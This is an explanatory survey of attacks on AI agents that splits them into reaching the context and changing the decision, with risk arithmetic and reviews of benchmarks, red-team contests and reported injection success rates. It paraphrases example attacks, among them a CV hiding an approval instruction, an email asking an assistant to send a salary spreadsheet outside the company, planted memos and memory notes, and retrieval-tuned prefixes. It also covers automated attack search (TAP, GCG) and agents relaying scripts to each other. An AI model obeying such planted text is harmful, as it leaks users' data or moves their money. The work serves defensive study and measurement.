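# Attacks on AI agents in two stages: reaching the context and changing the decision

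## The two stages of an attack on an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a command line, and uses what they return to choose its next action. Much of the text it processes comes from people other than its user. An outsider can therefore try to steer an agent by leaving text where the agent will read it, without breaking into any software. These attacks go by several names, chiefly prompt injection, data poisoning and tool-output attacks, and all of them must succeed at two stages. First, the attacker's material must get into what the model reads or learns from in training. Then the agent must act differently because of it. An attack can fail at either stage. The agent may never search the mailbox that contains the attacker's email, or the model may read a hostile web page and carry on with its task.

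### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent loop works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The program surrounding the model, known as the harness, first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools with their descriptions, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single request can take hundreds of tool calls.

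A model's context is everything it processes when it chooses its next action. In Codex, the context usually grows, because each new prompt begins with the previous one unchanged so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. A hostile sentence that arrives with the third tool result is therefore still there at the thirtieth call, unless the context has passed a set length. Codex then replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far, which may or may not include the hostile sentence.

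### Instructions and data in one context

Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight the model should give it. Other vendors use similar rankings, which the survey *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compiles into a single table. The provider's system prompt ranks near the top, the user's message in the middle, and tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents and messages from other agents at the bottom, with no authority. Text from a lower-ranked source is never supposed to override an instruction from a higher-ranked one, however commanding its tone. But vendors can only train models toward this behavior, and any text in the context can in principle influence the next action.

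*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model processes both instructions in the same way. David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges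 can manipulate into using them, and thinks the weakness may never be fully fixed.

Better labeling would not fully solve the problem, because users often want data to steer the agent. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to pay the latest electricity bill, where the amount and the account can only come from the bill. Similarly, an agent told to do whatever Alice requested in her email would have nothing to do if it treated the email purely as data. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests, handles this by identifying who owns each piece of text. One read action may return text from several owners, including text the task requires and text the agent reads by accident. Whoever wrote a required part is a participant and may legitimately shape the outcome. A participant attacks by seeking something beyond their authority,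 so the same sentence can be a proper request from one sender and an attack from another.

### An email assistant under attack

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injections, uses as its base case an assistant whose user wants a summary of the coming week's duties from a colleague's email. The email also contains a request for the assistant to send a salary spreadsheet to an outside address. A stranger with the same aim could email a user whose assistant has one tool that searches the mailbox and another that sends messages.

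When the user asks about a project, the search returns the ten most relevant messages, and the stranger's email may not be among them. The spreadsheet is then safe, but only because the email never reached the model, so the outcome doesn't show whether the model would have resisted the attack.

Suppose the search does return the email. The model may process it, write the summary the user wanted and send nothing, perhaps noting that one message contains an odd request. Or the model may do what the attacker wanted and issue a call to send the spreadsheet, but the attacker still doesn't receive it because the company's mail system rejects attachments to outside addresses.

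Without that rule, the agent sends the message. The user may well then receive a flawless summary. Wang (2026) calls this pattern dual completion in *Kill-Chain Canaries*. A monitor that checks only whether the user's task succeeded will miss the theft.

Three terms distinguish these outcomes. *Reach* means that attacker-controlled material enters the context. *Decision change* means that the agent chooses an action that serves the attacker and that it would not have chosen without that material. *Effect* means that the action takes place. The email that the search did not return had no reach. The email that the model only summarized had reach, but it led to no decision change or effect. The rejected call was a decision change without effect.

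Decision change is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires comparing what the agent did with what it would have done without the attack. Weng and colleagues express this comparison as a formula. Let *q* be the user's request, *C* everything the agent has read so far, and π the agent, whose next action is *a* = π(*q*, *C*). An attacker who adds text to one item turns *C* into *C′*, and the attack succeeds if π(*q*, *C′*) is not equivalent to *a* for the purposes of the task. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because an assistant that stopped its summary to warn the user would count as successfully attacked. (When they compute success rates, Weng and colleagues count only the cases in which the injected text achieves the attacker's goal.) The formula also treats the agent as always choosing the same action in the same context. Models usually pick their words partly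 at random, so a run with the attack and a run without it can differ by chance. Damianakis and Psounis therefore define the attacker's aim as a probability of success.

An attack can also change the contents of a call while the task and the tool stay the same. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave models a routine task, preparing a product offer, along with a planted memo claiming that the form required the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. The policy in the prompt restricted the use of those details, but models often copied them into the call anyway. The experiment captured the proposed calls on a local machine and did not send them anywhere. It therefore measured changed decisions, and Dong and colleagues do not present the results as completed theft. Whether a call had any effect would have depended on the software that receives it, which can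 block, alter or run the call.

### How material gets in

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., February 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which attackers steer other people's applications by planting prompts in data those applications are likely to retrieve. The paper demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion tools. At the time, most work on hostile prompts assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

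The channels have multiplied since then, along with the names.

| Channel | How the attacker's material gets in | Names in common use |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The agent opens a page that the attacker wrote or altered | Indirect prompt injection |
| Email | The attacker sends a message and the agent reads the inbox | Indirect prompt injection |
| Retrieved documents | A search over a document collection returns a planted text | Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection |
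| Memory | The agent loads a note that it or someone else stored earlier | Memory poisoning, a form of data poisoning |
| Tool results | A tool returns text that the attacker controls | Tool-output attack, indirect prompt injection |
| Tool descriptions | The harness puts the description into the prompt so that the model can choose a tool | Tool poisoning, a form of tool-output attack |
| Messages from other agents | One agent passes on what it has read to another | Indirect prompt injection |
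| Training data | The model learns from planted examples, and its weights carry the influence | Data poisoning |

These channels put different demands on the attacker. An attacker can email the victim directly, but a planted web page reaches the agent only if the agent visits it. If the agent searches for its material, the planted text must also look relevant to the search. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls a text that no search ever returns "a dud" and notes that attackers can improve their odds by writing one long message that touches on many topics. The harness supplies tool descriptions before the task begins, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. In Codex, descriptions can come from outside servers that users have added through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Those servers can change their list of tools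 during a conversation.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two places where an attacker's text can be stored. Text in a document store or mailbox stays there until a relevant query retrieves it, which gives the attacker repeated chances to reach the context. Some products load the assistant's long-term memory into every later conversation, so an entry planted there is almost certain to reach the context from then on. McHugh records persistence separately from delivery because an attack on memory enters once when something writes the note and again whenever the agent reads it.

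Training data differs from the other channels because planted examples affect the model before the agent starts, so they do not have to be in the context when it acts. The first stage is then getting the examples into the training set.

The three family names overlap because they sort attacks by different criteria. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it serve the attacker, and it is indirect when it arrives through content the agent reads. Data poisoning means planting material in a store that the system later draws on, whether training data, a document collection or memory. A tool-output attack arrives in what a tool returns or in the tool's description. The stranger's email fits all three because it contains a hostile instruction, sits in a mailbox that the assistant searches, and arrives as the result of a tool call. Other attacks fit only one, such as a hostile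 instruction that a user types into a chatbot, which is prompt injection, or a false price planted in a document collection with no instruction attached, which is data poisoning. Damianakis and Psounis treat tool poisoning, memory poisoning and injection between agents as familiar techniques moving through new channels. That is reasonable for studying how attackers write such text, but the channel matters a good deal to whether the text reaches the agent's context.

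### Finer divisions of the same path

Several groups have divided the path into smaller steps, often calling it a "kill chain", a computer security term for the sequence of steps in an intrusion. The scheme that Brodt and colleagues published in January 2026, and applied to thirty-six incidents and studies, has seven stages. Initial access ends once the attacker's text is in the context, so it coincides with reach. Privilege escalation is jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its training or instructions tell it to refuse. During reconnaissance, the injected text gets the model to find out which files and tools are available. Persistence keeps the text available beyond a single model call. Command and control lets the attacker send new instructions to an agent, provided the attack already persists there and the agent can fetch text from the internet. Lateral movement spreads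 the attack to other agents, users or devices. Actions on objective are the theft, payment or other outcome the attacker wanted.

Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can skip or merge stages. Because sending messages is part of the email assistant's job, the attacker may need no jailbreak, and the attack can pass from initial access directly to actions on objective. This leaves no separate stage for the model's choice. An email that the model ignored and an email that led it to make a call the mail system rejected would both appear as attacks that stopped after initial access, although they support different conclusions about the model. The five-stage scheme of the chip company NVIDIA (recon, poison, hijack, persist, impact) does have a named step between the planting and the damage. *SoK* (2025), a separate survey of trust and authorization, divides the decision into the belief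 the model forms from its context and the intent it derives from that belief. This division is useful when the attacker plants a false fact and leaves the model to draw the conclusion.

Other schemes come from experiments, which need stages that a computer can log. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which entrants attacked a simulated email assistant much like the one above. An entry won only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email, the defenses failed to detect it, the model called the sending tool, and the call had the right address and content. Two of the contest's four levels put the email into the context automatically, and in the other two a search had to retrieve it. The organizers also logged tool calls prompted by emails that a detector had caught, so their data show what the model would have done if the detector had missed them.

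Wang tracked attacks through a pair of agents by placing a canary, a unique string of characters, inside the hostile text. The first agent reads a web page and writes a summary into shared memory, which the second agent works from. An attack is *exposed* when the canary appears in any tool result, *persisted* when the first agent writes it to memory, *relayed* when the second agent reads it there, and *executed* when it appears in the arguments of an outgoing call. Exposure means the attack has reached the first agent's context, and relay means it has reached the second's. Persistence is harder to assign to a stage, since the first agent may have written the canary to memory by obeying the hostile text or by copying the page faithfully. Execution is similarly ambiguous, because the definition as worded would include a harmless report that quoted the hostile passage.

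Even so, the log can show where an attack failed, which a single success rate cannot. If the second agent never sends the forbidden message, the first agent may have dropped the hostile text from its summary, or the second may have read the text and declined to act on it. The success rate is zero in both cases. In the first case, we don't learn how the second agent would behave if a less careful partner passed the text along, and models differed sharply in what they wrote to memory in Wang's runs, where every attack was exposed.

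## What follows from definitions and probability alone

An attack can have an effect only if it changed a decision, and it can change a decision only if it reached the agent. The probability of an effect is therefore a product of three factors:

P(effect) = P(reach) × P(decision change | reach) × P(effect | decision change)

The bar means "given", so the second factor is the share of attacks that change a decision among those that reached the context. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any agent and any attack, provided that all the probabilities describe the same attacks on the same agent.

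Suppose a stranger's email enters the context in 2% of an assistant's tasks. It changes the assistant's decision in 30% of those tasks, and the mail system carries out 80% of the resulting calls. The risk per task is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0048, or 0.48%. Over 1,000 independent tasks, the chance that the mail system carries out at least one such call is 1 − 0.9952¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

Halving any one of the factors halves the risk per task to 0.24%, so the formula alone gives no reason to defend one stage rather than another. Over 1,000 tasks, one halving lowers the risk only to about 91%. Getting it below 5% would require a per-task risk of about 0.005%, which is about 94 times lower than the original.

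### What favors one stage over another

The choice depends on things the formula leaves out, such as how much each defense disrupts legitimate work. A filter that drops half of all hostile email may also drop messages the user needed. A rule against sending attachments outside the company is a serious obstacle for people who send them daily, but doesn't affect those who never do.

Some factors can be reduced further than others. Training might lower a model's 30% to 3% and then stop helping, whereas a mail server that refuses every outside address reduces the last factor to zero for this kind of theft.

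An attacker who can send twice as many emails for free can make up for a halving of any factor, as long as the attempts succeed or fail independently. Sending more emails does not help against a rule that refuses every attempt. Attackers can also improve their text, but some factors have more room to rise than others. In the example, reach could rise fiftyfold before it hit 100%, the factor for decision change could rise a little more than threefold, and the factor for effect could rise by only a quarter.

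Low reach is therefore weak protection if it is low only because nobody has tried to raise it. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that searches for natural questions never returned ordinary attack text from any of eleven document collections. When they added a short prefix tuned to the question, which cost about 21 US cents on some commercial services, searches of most collections returned the attack text almost every time. If reach in the example rose from 2% to 100% and nothing else changed, the risk per task would be 24%.

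### The main error: borrowing the middle factor

Researchers often estimate the second factor, the probability that an attack changes the agent's decision once it reaches the context, with a forced-exposure test. The test puts the attack into the context and counts how often the agent complies. That rate can't be multiplied by a figure for reach from another source, because the second factor is conditional on reach and has to be measured on attacks that got in by the route under study.

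*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's objective as the probability that the agent takes the target action given that a tool has returned the attacker's text. This is a sound measure of how an agent behaves once it has been exposed to the text. Automated revisions to the text raised the success rate against one model from 32.9% to 47.8%. The experiment could not show whether a search would return the revised text more or less often than the original, because the attacker's text always replaced the content the agent read.

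Both factors depend on the wording of the attacker's text. To be retrieved, the text must resemble the user's question, and the words added for that purpose may make the instruction that follows look more relevant to the task, or stranger. Chang and colleagues saw changes in both directions with GPT-4o-mini. Text built for retrieval raised one attack's success from 4% under forced exposure to 26%, and lowered another's from 87% to 64%, although the search returned it every time. Their formal problem statement treats retrieval as ensuring that the agent executes the instruction. Their results are good evidence against this, since GPT-4o ran the attacker's script in only 2% to 4% of runs in which a single agent had retrieved the email.

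Filtering also makes the factors dependent, because the attacks that survive a filter are rarely a random sample. The closest published version of the identity is in *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), which gives the risk of a forbidden output as *q* × *p*(open) + (1 − *q*) × *p*(closed). *q* is the probability that a defense leaves the forbidden string visible to the model, and the two *p* terms are the rates of forbidden output when the string is visible and when it is not. The second term covers cases where the model produces the string without having seen it. If a separate check then misses at most a share *r* of bad proposals, the risk of executing a bad proposal is at most *r* times the total.

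The experiment used two very small models, so its numbers are weak evidence about current agents, but they illustrate the arithmetic well. With no defense, attacks using a document that asked for a marker word never worked, those using a record that contained another customer's secret worked in 19% of runs, and those using a tool result that named a forbidden tool worked in 94%.

| Defense | Attacks still visible | Success among visible attacks | Overall success | Overall success if the middle rate had stayed at 37.5% |
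|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 45.8% | 9.1% | 4.2% | 17.2% |
| Filter for other customers' records | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 25.0% |

The filter for suspicious lines removed every attack of the third kind, the one that usually worked, so it did four times better than its effect on visibility would predict. The filter for other customers' records removed only attacks of the second kind, which had seldom succeeded, so the remaining attacks were more dangerous on average than the original mix. Halving the share of attacks that reach the context halves the risk only if the attacks that still reach it are as likely to succeed, on average, as those removed.

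### Why tasks are seldom independent

The 99% figure assumed that the outcome of each task is independent of the others. Suppose instead that the 30% is an average across users: three in ten have a model that always obeys the email, and the other seven have one that never does. The average risk per task is still 0.48%, and the average user still has 4.8 thefts per 1,000 tasks. But the chance that a given user has at least one theft in those 1,000 tasks falls to about 30%, and the users who have any average about sixteen.

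Real deployments probably lie between these extremes. Failures cluster across users because many users share a model and one planted document can turn up in many similar searches. Failures also cluster within a task. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a violation at one step corrupts the context for the steps that follow. If an attacker studies failed attempts and revises the text, later attempts also depend on earlier ones and are more likely to succeed.

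The chance of at least one effect can never exceed the sum of the individual chances, whether or not they are independent. For 1,000 tasks at 0.48% that sum is 480%, which is no limit at all, so the bound helps only when the individual risks are tiny. *CausalArmor* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the steps of a single task. It bounds the probability that the agent takes any malicious privileged action by *T* × *M* × e^−(β+γ), where *T* is the number of steps and *M* the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when the suspect text is absent, and γ is the extra margin from cleaning that text. Doubling the number of steps doubles the bound, and β+γ must grow by about 0.69 to cancel this. The result assumes that β is positive at every step and against every malicious action, which is a strong assumption for a long task.

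### Decision change as a comparison

Decision change is a counterfactual, so a log that contains a harmful call does not show that the attack caused it. The user's request and the agent's other reading, memory and tools must be the same with and without the attacker's material. Because models are partly random, the comparison is between two probabilities:

Δ = P(attacker's action | state with the material) − P(attacker's action | state without it)

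If an assistant sends the spreadsheet to the outside address in 1% of runs without the email and 31% of runs with it, the email raises the rate by 30 percentage points.

The comparison run should leave out only the attack. Deleting the whole email would also delete the duties the user asked about, so the two runs would differ for reasons other than the attack. Alpay and Alpay pair each attack with a harmless version that keeps the permitted content, then subtract the harmless version's rate of forbidden output from the attack's. None of their 288 control runs produced a forbidden output, so the subtraction changed nothing there, but it could matter with an agent that sometimes produces forbidden output without being attacked. The two runs must also match until the attack arrives, so *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) replays a clean run's own tool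 calls with the attack inserted.

### Noninterference, and the bill that has to interfere

In computer security, the absence of such differences is called *noninterference*. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described it in 1982 as a rule for computers that hold secrets: what an uncleared user sees must not depend on the secret inputs. The corresponding rule for agents is that protected actions, such as payments, must not depend on the untrusted content. An agent with this property has a middle factor of zero for every possible attack on those actions, however likely the attack is to reach the context.

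Noninterference is a claim about pairs of runs, so a single log cannot establish it. Alpay and Alpay state a version that allows the probability of a forbidden outcome to differ by at most ε between any feasible attacker's text and its harmless counterpart. Testing can refute this version by finding a larger difference, but it cannot establish either version, because attackers may write text that the testers never tried.

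Few builders of agent defenses promise the full property. *PACE* (2026) uses a probabilistic version as a standard for comparison but does not claim to meet it. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes complete tracking of indirect influence as impractical while the model's reasoning is opaque. Working systems such as FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), enforce narrower guarantees by labeling data and tracking the labels.

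A deeper difficulty is that full noninterference would make many agents useless. In the electricity bill example from Weng and colleagues, if the payment cannot depend on the bill's contents, the agent must make the same payment whether the bill is for $80 or $95. Suppose an honest bill is equally likely to name any of *n* accounts and the agent has no other source for the account. An agent that satisfies noninterference will then pick the right account with probability at most 1/*n*, however capable its model.

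The obvious remedy is to permit some influence, but then the policy must specify which. Alpay and Alpay's definition compares only texts that share the same permitted information. If the policy permits the account number, it also permits a forged one, and the definition does not count the resulting theft as a violation. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) would let the decision depend on the task-relevant content of untrusted data and require that adversarial, task-irrelevant manipulation never alter the decision. This requirement covers a request for the user's passwords in a bill, but it does not rule out a false account number, because the account number is relevant to paying the bill.

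Siu and colleagues count an instruction as an indirect prompt injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's goal. If the user has asked the agent to follow a recipe, the recipe site's instruction to bake at 350°F is therefore acceptable, but an instruction on the same site to send out the user's data is not. Siu and colleagues also class an instruction on the recipe page about which payment method to use for the ingredients as a violation, even though the purchase serves the user's goal. This conflicts with their formal condition on sources, which is satisfied whenever the action serves the goal and would therefore allow the instruction.

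Another approach is *endorsement*, which means treating an untrusted value as trusted after it passes a check. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) sets a sensible standard for the check: an attacker may be able to make it fail but must not be able to get a value of their choice accepted. Comparing the account on the bill with one the user saved earlier would meet this standard. Asking a second model whether the value looks right would not, because the value could contain text that persuades the model.

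Endorsing untrusted data weakens the formal guarantees. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of agent programs, a plan without endorsements must comply with the policy even if an attacker fully controls the model, provided the developer has labeled the data sources correctly and kept the checks in place. A plan that endorses untrusted data can carry it past those checks, as happened in the two attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests. *PerMIT* (2026) proves that untrusted memory can affect an agent's behavior only through what the user saw and approved. The theorem does not cover cases where the displayed text misleads the user.

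### The argument about context-dependent tasks

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a systematization by Wang, Li and colleagues (February 2026), criticizes the field over this difficulty. It calls a task *context-dependent* when the user has authorized the agent to choose its actions based on what it observes while working. Examples include paying a bill and following the instructions in a project's readme file.

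Of the 41 defenses they collected up to October 2025, 34 treat the user's prompt as the only standard for a legitimate action. These 34 cannot support tasks that the prompt doesn't fully specify, though some can if a person steps in. All five benchmarks they reviewed contain only tasks that the prompt specifies in full. They argue that a defense can therefore block or ignore the context without lowering its score, so the benchmarks overstate both how safe it is and how useful it would be in practice.

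The last step is sound if the first two are. For any design that keeps untrusted content from affecting the action at all, the first follows from the arithmetic of the bill. But isolation can be partial. A planner can decide, before the agent opens anything, to pay the amount on the bill to the account on the bill, and ordinary software can then fill in the two values without showing them to the planner. The bill's author can't change the sequence of actions, and the agent can still pay. But the values remain exposed, so the agent would send money to a forged account number.

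The request to do whatever Alice asked in her email is a harder case, because a plan made before reading the email cannot include an action that the email determines. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* reaches the same conclusion about "follow the instructions on screen". That request contains nothing definite to endorse, so the system asks the user for a more specific task. This is reasonable for a cautious product, though the user then has to do some of the work they wanted to delegate.

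Wang and colleagues group both situations together. Their benchmark, AgentPI, has five task types: using a named tool, filling in a value from something the agent has read, choosing a branch of an if-else instruction, calculating from observed data, and following instructions in a document the user has pointed to. In the first type, the user names the tool, so the choice of tool hardly depends on context. Two of the tested defenses stopped almost all attacks on this type, while attacks on values, branches and calculations often still worked. This pattern supports their general point that checking whether the user's request allows a tool cannot reveal when the agent used the right tool for a wrong reason.

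### Memory, chains of agents and training data

The identity assumes a single pass from reach to effect, and three kinds of attack strain that assumption.

With persistent memory, the output of one pass becomes the input of another. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, study documents that cause an assistant to store a false note about its user. Success requires that the system write the note, that a later conversation retrieve it and that the model act on it. Reach in the later conversation is then itself a product:

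P(later reach) = P(first reach) × P(note written | first reach) × P(note retrieved | note written)

A defense that stops the agent from writing the note keeps the attack from changing the agent's decision in the first conversation and from reaching the context of any later one. In some systems, a separate program watches the conversation and writes the note, so the agent makes no decision at that point.

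Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately and also reported combined rates. A practical reason for separating them was that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the planted note in only 15 of 200 attempts aimed at later actions, too few to study what happens next. But multiplying the separately measured averages gives the correct combined rate only if notes that are easy to plant are neither more nor less likely than the others to be retrieved and used.

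Memory also breaks independence between tasks. If one exposure has a 0.6% chance of planting a note, and each later conversation has a 50% chance of retrieving a planted note and acting on it, the chance of any harm levels off at 0.6% however many conversations follow. But a user whose agent has stored the note can expect 50 harmful conversations in the next 100. A success rate per task doesn't show this concentration of harm, and a rate per attack may not either. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if it leaks private data, triggers a forbidden action or causes harm after the attacker has stopped supplying input. Its overall rate therefore combines immediate and delayed harm, although it can also report them separately.

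In a chain of agents, the agent that acts may never receive the attacker's text. Chang and colleagues tested a system in which one agent retrieved email and another ran code. With GPT-4o, the attacker's script ran in up to 80% of trials, against 2% to 4% for a single agent. They suggest that the code-running agent trusted the script from the other agent because it saw neither the hostile email nor the user's request. They had also adapted the attack text for the multi-agent system, so the structure may not explain the whole difference. Reach has to include material derived from the attacker's text, or this attack would count as an effect without reach. The counterfactual also has to cover the whole chain, because if the test removes the email but leaves the script in place, the second agent will behave as before.

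The two-stage description fits training-data poisoning least well, because the poison sits in the model's weights and only a trigger, which may be an ordinary phrase the user types, has to appear at run time. If the first stage is taken to be entry into the training set, the probability of a successful attack is still a product, but it has more factors: the probability that the model learns the behavior, that the trigger appears, that the model then acts on it, and that the action takes effect. A guarantee about untrusted content in the context does not cover such attacks, and Alpay and Alpay exclude them from their threat model.

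Poisoning the training data also changes the counterfactual. Removing the trigger and running the agent again shows only the trigger's effect. Measuring the poison's effect requires a second model, trained in the same way on the same data without the planted examples, and both models must be given the same context with the trigger in it. Independence is also weakest here, because everyone who uses the poisoned model is exposed to the same flaw, so a trigger that works for one user will probably work for the rest.

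## Experiments that place the attack in the model's context

Forced-exposure tests put hostile text where the agent is certain to read it, so they estimate only the middle factor of the risk equation, the probability that an attack changes the agent's decision once it has reached the context. Because these tests don't depend on a search returning the right email, researchers can run thousands of trials and try the same attacks on many models.

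### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

InjecAgent (Zhan and colleagues) is one of two 2024 benchmarks that shaped how researchers run these tests. Its 1,054 cases put the attack in the result of the agent's first tool call. GPT-4 followed the planted instructions in 24% of trials, according to *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026). The agent is almost certain to see an attack placed in the first result, but the benchmark doesn't test hostile text that appears later in a task.

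AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a Slack team chat, with tools that read and change their contents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes more than 900 combinations of a user's task with an attacker's task. The attack text fills placeholders where an outsider's words would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks whether an email was sent or money was transferred in the simulated environment.

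Hofer and colleagues' experiments show why it is worth checking whether the agent takes the attacker's action. To guide their search for attacks, they had GPT-5-mini judge from the agent's first response whether the agent intended to comply. Of the cases the judge counted as successes, the attacker's action followed in only 52.3% when the target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 29.4% when it was GPT-5.

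An agent in AgentDojo is certain to see the attack only if it carries out the user's task. It passes the test if it never opens the file with the planted text, or if it tries to follow the planted instructions but gets the tool call wrong. The benchmark therefore also gives the model each attacker's task on its own, as if the user had requested it, to check that the model can do it. Hofer and colleagues suspect that another small model, Gemma3-4B, resisted attacks partly because it was bad at using tools.

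The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, has since repaired and extended AgentDojo. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which CAISI published in January 2025 and updated that December, describes several days of this work. Staff fixed bugs in the default scenarios and added attacks with more serious consequences, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger. The agent often complied with these attacks too.

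### Adaptive attacks and repeated attempts

CAISI tested an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ranked among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack worked in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack worked in 81% of cases. The new attacks also succeeded in the bank, travel and chat environments without being adapted to them. Since the model was the same throughout, the 11% rate reflected the age of the existing attacks at least as much as the model's resistance.

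An attacker can also try again. Across five attacker tasks, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed. The 80% therefore means that attempts are not independent, because attacks fail nearly every time in some cases and succeed nearly every time in others. CAISI also found large differences between the five tasks, which the average hides. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script worked often, while mass theft of files worked less often.

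Hofer and colleagues automated the search for better attacks. One of their two methods, TAP, has a language model write candidate attacks, scores the target's responses and revises the most promising candidates. The other, GCG, uses the target's gradients to choose strings of tokens that make it more likely to comply. TAP succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B and GCG in 24.1%, even though TAP needs no access to the model's internals. Choosing GCG's tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradients.

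Against GPT-5, TAP's success rate fell to 4.7%. Hofer and colleagues also report that TAP broke 30% of the 80 task pairs within four attempts. Each attempt consisted of a fresh search for an attack followed by six runs of the text it produced. The 30% must count any success among as many as 24 runs, because four single runs with an average success rate of 4.7% could break at most about 19% of the pairs.

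These rates depend heavily on the attacker. The 4.7% comes from text that GPT-5 wrote to work across many tasks. When GPT-5-mini wrote the text instead, the rate was 0.4%, which alone would have made the target seem about twelve times as safe. Even GPT-5's text never worked on the travel tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had kept out of the search.

Attacks also transferred poorly between model families. GCG text tuned to Qwen3-4B worked in 25% to 36% of runs on a larger Qwen model, but in under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hofer and colleagues conclude that needing to query the target is a meaningful barrier. That seems right for a company's private agent, whose tools and prompts outsiders can't easily copy, but anyone can buy access to the commercial models.

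### Rates for recent models

Developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed in system cards, their safety reports on new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers the results OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card in August. The largest gap was between direct and indirect attacks. Direct attacks sent through chat by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of cases. Indirect attacks, which are hidden in content that an agent processes, succeeded against Sol in 3.77% of cases, and against Terra and Luna, the other two models in the family, in 3.32% and 2.94%.

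Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results by setting and number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A single rate for Opus 4.6 would be almost meaningless because results varied so much by setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

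*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a much larger test of frontier models, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Entrants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, and they succeeded against every model. The paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK government institutes.

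Each model faced about 21,000 attacks on average, so even one that failed once in 10,000 attempts would probably have failed at least once. The competition shows that none of the 13 models is immune, but it counts a model as broken whether it fails once in 10,000 attempts or once in ten.

### Grading what happens after exposure

In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) graded 14,560 runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek Harness, an open-source agent framework. They combined 35 attacker goals with 16 kinds of content, delivered each combination as plain text and as a file, and worded every case in 13 ways. The sensitive tools, such as those for sending email or transferring money, were dummies that only recorded the call, so the experiment measured what the agent decided to do, and its decisions had no real effect.

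A rule-based judge searched each log for exact evidence, such as a call containing the attacker's address. It counted 5.6% of runs as full successes and 2.0% as partial compliance. In 68.4% the agent explicitly refused, and in another 21.6% the hostile content reached the model but the log met neither criterion for success. The attack failed in both of these last two groups, but an agent that recognizes an attack and one that happens to ignore it may behave differently when the wording changes. The categories don't record whether the agent finished the user's task, so it is unclear how the refusals affected that task.

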